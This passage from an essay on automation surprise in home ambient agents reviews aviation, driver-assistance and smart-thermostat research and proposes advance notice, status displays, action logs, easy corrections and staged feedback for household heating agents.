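The exception also needs a narrow definition. A cold bedroom can eventually harm someone's health, so a manufacturer could describe almost any heating decision as an emergency. A short list of measurable triggers, such as gas above a set concentration or pipes near freezing, makes this harder. A household can approve the list in advance for its members but not for its guests. For a guest, only the danger itself can justify the action, and a bedroom cold enough to make someone mutter a complaint at 11 pm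 is not nearly dangerous enough.

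## Surprise at what the system has done

A resident who wakes at three in an overheated bedroom may not know why the agent turned up the heating at eleven. Researchers first studied this kind of automation surprise in airliners, after computers took over much of the control of speed, course and altitude.

### Surprises in the cockpit

Pilots describing incidents with flight computers asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, including joint work with Charles Billings. They concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

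- The system acts without an immediately preceding command.
- The user's mental picture of how it works has gaps.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

An ambient agent meets the first condition almost by definition. It tends to meet the second because its behaviour depends on sensors, learned habits and permissions that somebody may have set months ago, and households get no training in how these work. A guest may know nothing about the agent. It meets the third partly because designers keep ambient devices quiet to avoid disturbing people, and a quiet device gives little feedback.

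Pilots usually discovered their misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they had less time to recover than if they had noticed it on the displays, which they rarely did. The resident who wakes up hot also learns what the agent did from its effect.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, looked for gaps in pilots' knowledge by having 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen already flew the aircraft in regular service, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers included events designed to reveal such gaps and asked the pilots questions during quieter stretches of the flight.

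Most pilots handled routine tasks well, such as changing the route, but they did much worse with rare events. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked them how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it didn't know why it mattered.

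Only one pilot could predict every mode indication that would appear during the takeoff roll. Later, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the final descent, and its indication disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Experience made a major difference on only three of the tasks, though experienced pilots were also less likely to forget to activate a mode after entering new targets.

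The pilots described the abandoned takeoff instead of performing it, and some might have remembered the missing step if they had been at the controls. Even so, they were trained professionals, and most of them used the equipment at work. People at home probably have larger gaps in their understanding of their devices, although their mistakes are usually less dangerous. The vanished indication also shows that a light going out is a poor way for a home device to report a fault.

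### Overtrust or failed sense-making

*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots to compare two explanations for why automation surprises people. The first is that people trust reliable automation too much and stop checking it. The second is that people interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and overlook signs that don't fit until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. The second explanation treats surprise as a failure of sense-making, which can happen to someone who is paying attention.

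The pilots estimated to have about three surprises a year each were asked about the most recent one, and 180 described an event.

 

In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. The table compares each explanation's predictions with the pilots' answers.

| | Overtrust | Failed sense-making | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust afterwards | Falls considerably | Need not fall | Unchanged in 59% of cases |
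| Who notices | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot 89%, an alert 7%, a colleague 5% |
| Main cause | Too much trust, poor awareness | Poor understanding of the system | "System malfunction" in 63% of cases |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the answers favour failed sense-making. The evidence on causes is weaker than the table suggests, because the pilots mostly blamed a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker interpret this as poor understanding because certified aircraft systems seldom fail, which is plausible but is not what the pilots reported. Pilots also named overtrust in 38 of the 180 events, or 21 per cent. The paper's figure of 12 per cent is overtrust's share of all 315 reasons.

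The survey also relies on memory, so it can't include surprises that nobody noticed, and pilots may forget those that a colleague caught early. The 89 per cent therefore doesn't show how many misunderstandings pilots detect. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that people may prefer to remember solving a problem themselves, and that volunteers may differ from other pilots. The result on trust is also weaker evidence than it looks, because half of these pilots had flown at least 7,500 hours and one odd event should hardly change their opinion.

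Overtrust could explain some events and failed sense-making others. Overtrust is a reason to remind people to check the system, while failed sense-making is a reason to show them how it works and what it will do next. Reminders are of little use in a household, because no one there is responsible for supervising the thermostat.

### Drivers and the functions of their cars

Cars with several levels of automation give drivers more opportunities for mode confusion. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 drivers on a public highway in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, assisted driving that required supervision with hands on the wheel, and a higher level that let the driver do something else until the car signalled them to take over. A driver hidden in the back seat simulated the higher level.

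Five of the 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel, or let them hover beside it, during assisted driving. Some may have been testing the car, so not all five necessarily mistook the mode. Three others were unsure which mode they were in after their first takeover. Two of these three had expected the car to return to assisted driving, but it had returned to manual. That error is dangerous because the driver may wait for the car to steer when it no longer will.

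Drivers also tried 19 times to switch on the higher level when it was unavailable. The paper's text attributes these attempts to four drivers, but its table lists 15. The car didn't explain why the attempts failed, and some drivers repeated them.

A more basic mistake is not knowing that a function exists. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent cars. According to a catalogue of standard equipment, all the cars had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping assistance, which steers to help keep the car in its lane. Yet 17.1 per cent of owners believed they had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 per cent believed they had no lane keeping assistance.

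About 78 per cent of owners felt very or fully confident in their answers about lane keeping assistance, slightly more than for cruise control, although they got lane keeping wrong more often. Predicted accuracy for lane keeping rose from about 61 per cent among owners of 2021 models to over 90 per cent among owners of 2025 models.

Mohammad and colleagues checked the answers against the catalogue, not the cars, so a few owners counted as wrong may have been right. Because every car supposedly had both functions, the study also could not detect owners wrongly claiming a function their car lacked, which may be the more dangerous mistake.

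### What ignorance does to consent

A carmaker could not soundly argue that a customer among the 29 per cent consented to lane keeping assistance by driving for a year without switching it off. That customer did not choose to leave it on, so their conduct does not meet Simmons's first condition for tacit consent, that the person is aware their consent is in question.

The carmaker might reply that the customer agreed to the whole car, including its safety equipment. People can agree to a bundle without knowing every item in it, and many would be happy with this one. But agreeing to let the manufacturer choose the equipment is weaker than agreeing to a function that sometimes turns the steering wheel. The customer also has no practical way to withdraw consent, because people don't look for the switch to a function they think they don't have.

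Asking customers whether they know what their car can do would miss many who are mistaken, because people can be confident and wrong. Experience is better evidence, since among owners who were both correct and confident, the most common reason was that they had used the function. A dealer could let buyers try lane keeping once, so that they know what it does, and then get their consent by letting them choose whether to leave it on.

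The first buyer's choice doesn't cover later drivers. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,466 drivers, including people who had recently rented or borrowed a car. Most of those cars had adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and most of the drivers used them when available. Few said that anyone had talked to them about the functions, though borrowers were about twice as likely to say so as renters. A guest in an automated home is in a similar position to a renter, but usually has no manual.

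### A thermostat that learned from a visit

The Nest thermostat, launched in 2011, builds a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people make. It also switches to an "away" temperature if it detects no movement for about two hours. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought a Nest. Ten households also kept diaries for three weeks.

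Most participants liked the Nest overall, especially its design and the option to control it by phone, but they were less happy with its learning. One man said in February 2012 that it understood what he found comfortable, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had disliked the heat during a visit, so the family turned the temperature down, and the thermostat began to treat the change as a daily habit.

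All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions are present here. The thermostat changed the temperature without a new command, the family didn't know what it would learn from their adjustment, and it gave no clear sign that it had treated a one-day change for a visitor as the family's routine.

Participants were mostly men with technical skills who could afford a $249 thermostat. They had chosen the device and were interested in how it worked, so a tenant whose home came with one would probably understand it less.

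People can also be surprised by rules they wrote themselves. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) classifies faults in such rules, including missing conditions, faulty conditions and actions that use the wrong data. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) points out that the word "if" doesn't distinguish an event from a lasting state. For example, some software checks the rule "If the bedroom is below 18 degrees and it is after 10 pm, turn on the heating" only when the temperature falls below 18. If that happens at 9:30 pm, the time condition isn't met, and the heating stays off all night even though both conditions hold from 10 pm.

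Field studies of newer agents that act unprompted in ordinary homes appear to be lacking, so Yang and Newman's study is still the closest evidence despite its age. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) evaluates household robots that act unasked, but a language model plays the person who lives with them. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia said how they would respond to imagined events. If a speaker ordered goods by itself, one participant would cancel the order and remove the credit card. If it activated without a prompt, another would unplug it and warn the others in the room. These predictions may not match behaviour, but they suggest that a household may react to a surprise more drastically than a pilot, who can't stop using the aircraft.

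### Notice before the action

Advance notice can prevent a surprise if it reaches the person and makes sense to them. In *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove 20 people twice along a 17-kilometre route near Eindhoven. The passengers watched animal videos in the back seat, with a partition hiding the driver, and imagined that the car was driving itself. On one of the rides, a wristband vibrated shortly before manoeuvres such as lane changes.

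Passengers were surprised by the car even though nothing had failed. One didn't understand why it had braked hard with no vehicle in front, and another expected it to overtake a slow car, but it didn't. A home agent can also surprise people by not acting when they expect it to. If it turned up the heat on Monday when a resident said "it's freezing in here", but does nothing when they say it again on Tuesday, the resident will wonder what has changed.

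Passengers reacted differently to the vibration. One found it distracting but felt more confident. Another spent most of the ride watching the road, not knowing when the next warning would come, and a third disliked "the constant report from the car". Passengers also differed in how much they wanted to follow events, spending between 0.4 and 66 per cent of a ride looking around. Those who looked around a lot on one ride tended to do so on the other, which suggests that people should be able to choose how much notice they get.

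Dong and colleagues used the vibration to prompt reflection and did not test it as a remedy. The vibration also did not indicate which manoeuvre was coming, so a more informative notice might work better. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of furniture that moves by itself, wanted the system to state what it would do and why. Many also wanted to confirm a movement before it began, which a notice alone does not allow.

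### Status during the action

Notice doesn't help a resident who was asleep or looking away, so the agent also needs a visible status. Woods and Sarter distinguish available data from observable data, which people can interpret without much mental work. The cockpit already displayed its modes, but one pilot said changes could sneak in unless you stared at the display. Woods and Sarter recommend displays that highlight changes, show what will happen next, and let people spot something abnormal at a glance.

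On the bedside clock, "Heating: auto" would display the system's status but hardly show what the system is doing. "Bedroom 15° to 16°, off at 11:24" shows the change and when it will end. This message also lets a resident who dislikes the plan stop it before the room warms up.

The evidence that better displays prevent confusion is mixed. Some drivers in Kim and colleagues' study lost track of the mode even though they had a visual display and sounds. In an earlier road study that Kim and colleagues discuss, drivers often noticed a change from the car's speed before they saw it on the display, and missed an accidental deactivation despite a sound. In Mohammad and colleagues' survey, owners who were correct and confident often cited clear feedback, but people who use a function more also see more of its feedback, so the feedback may not be why they were correct and confident.

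A status display can also be wrong. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) describes a test of the dashboard symbol that shows whether a car has detected the lane. The test compares the symbol with the confidence of a separate detection system viewing the same road, and with how the driver controls the car. A manufacturer could similarly check a home agent's "Heating on" display against a thermometer on the radiator. If the display shows only the command the agent sent, it will still show "Heating on" when the boiler has failed.

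### A record afterwards

A resident who missed both the notice and the status can still check a log of what the agent did. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts reminders on a person's phone. On every run, it logs the data it examined, its decision about each reminder, its reasoning, any settings it changed and any errors. One author tried it on their own data. This shows that an agent can keep such a log, but not that a household would read it or understand the agent better.

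Scientific American's *Living with the Nest #2* describes one enthusiast's experience with a Nest thermostat's daily summary, which attributed extra cooling to hot weather and marked a day at the lake with an "away" icon. The owner found the summary useful even though it arrived after the event, because an ordinary thermostat had shown nothing about how much the system was running.

For the remark at 11 pm, a useful record could be four lines long:

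| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | 11:04 pm, bedroom heating raised from 15 to 16 degrees for 20 minutes |
| Evidence | Heard "it's freezing in here"; window closed |
| What the agent inferred | The resident wanted the bedroom warmer |
| Permission | Bedroom rule, agreed in October |

The last two lines need to be separate because either can be wrong without the other. If the resident was talking to a friend on the phone, the agent's inference was wrong but its permission was valid. If the October rule had expired, the inference was correct but the agent no longer had permission to act. If the record gave only "user preference" as the reason, a reader couldn't tell which mistake occurred.

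The agent's code should write these entries from the inputs it used at the time. If a language model writes the explanation the next morning, it may produce a sensible reason that played no part in the decision. The record also includes something the resident muttered in private, so the household has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

### Correcting the agent and teaching it

Understanding what happened helps little if the person can only switch everything off. Woods and Sarter criticise systems that offer only fully automatic or fully manual operation, because the person either contributes nothing or takes over alone, often when the situation is already getting worse. They argue that people need ways to redirect the automation while it keeps working. In a bedroom, that could mean changing the end time or excluding the baby's room while keeping the rest of the plan.

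Making corrections easy also gives the agent better information, because people let small errors pass when fixing them is a nuisance. *Robots That Take Initiative* builds this assumption into its simulated resident. If the robot has put a laptop on the sofa and the resident will soon need it on the desk, the resident moves it straight there. But if the resident doesn't need an object and the robot has put it somewhere reasonable, they may leave it, and the robot gets no correction to learn from.

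The Nest thermostat poses the opposite risk, because it can learn too much from a correction. Yang and Newman propose "exception flagging", which would let people mark a change as temporary so that the thermostat doesn't learn from it. They also propose "incidental intelligibility", in which people pick up how the system works while using it for something else. A single screen could do both by offering "Just today" and "Every day" when someone turns the temperature down. The choice would record any exception and show that the thermostat learns. If nobody chooses, "Just today" is the safer default, because having to adjust the temperature once more is better than being surprised every day by a habit the thermostat learned by mistake.

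Participants in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) valued an agent that applied their preferences across several devices without manual configuration. Systems that stored a preference as a property of the room, such as its temperature or brightness, also preserved it better when the devices changed. For example, a household that replaces a radiator with a heat pump can still use the preference "bedroom at 18 degrees" but not "radiator valve at 3".

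An agent can surprise people even when it learns correctly, because learning changes how it behaves. If a resident worked out in October how the agent responds to complaints about the cold, and the agent has revised its rules since then, the resident's understanding is out of date by January. An agent that learns should therefore report changes to its rules more prominently than the individual actions that follow from them.

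### When feedback becomes another interruption

These remedies all add messages, and each one interrupts the resident. Suppose an agent makes 12 small changes a day and reports every one, and the resident would object to one in 100. The resident has to read 100 messages over about eight days to find the one that matters, and will probably stop before then. If the agent sends messages only about its most unusual actions, say 5 in every 100, and these include 80 per cent of the objectionable ones, the resident reads about six messages for each useful one. But one objectionable action in five then appears only in the record.

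Woods and Sarter describe the same trade-off in the cockpit. A sound that plays whenever the automation is active gives too much feedback, while an alarm at a fixed threshold often comes too early or too late. They suggest feedback that gets stronger in stages as the automation struggles or takes more extreme action. Without it, automation can compensate for a fault with no outward sign until it reaches its limit. An autopilot can hold an icing aircraft level until it can no longer compensate, then hand a worsening problem to an unprepared crew. A heating agent can likewise run a failing boiler harder every night, so the household learns of the fault only when the bedroom goes cold.

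Staged feedback for a home might look like this:

| Event | Feedback |
|---|---|
| One degree of heating, within the agreed limits | An entry in the record |
| A change to the agent's own schedule | A message on the clock the next morning |
| An hour of heating that hasn't warmed the room | A silent message at once |
| Carbon monoxide | A loud alarm |

Timing matters as well as strength. Woods and Sarter observe that trouble demands more of people's attention, and that clumsy automation adds its own demands at those moments. A parent settling a crying baby at 11 pm doesn't need to know that the hall light has dimmed. The agent can wait until morning to send that message or leave it in the record, but it should still interrupt if the baby's room is overheating.
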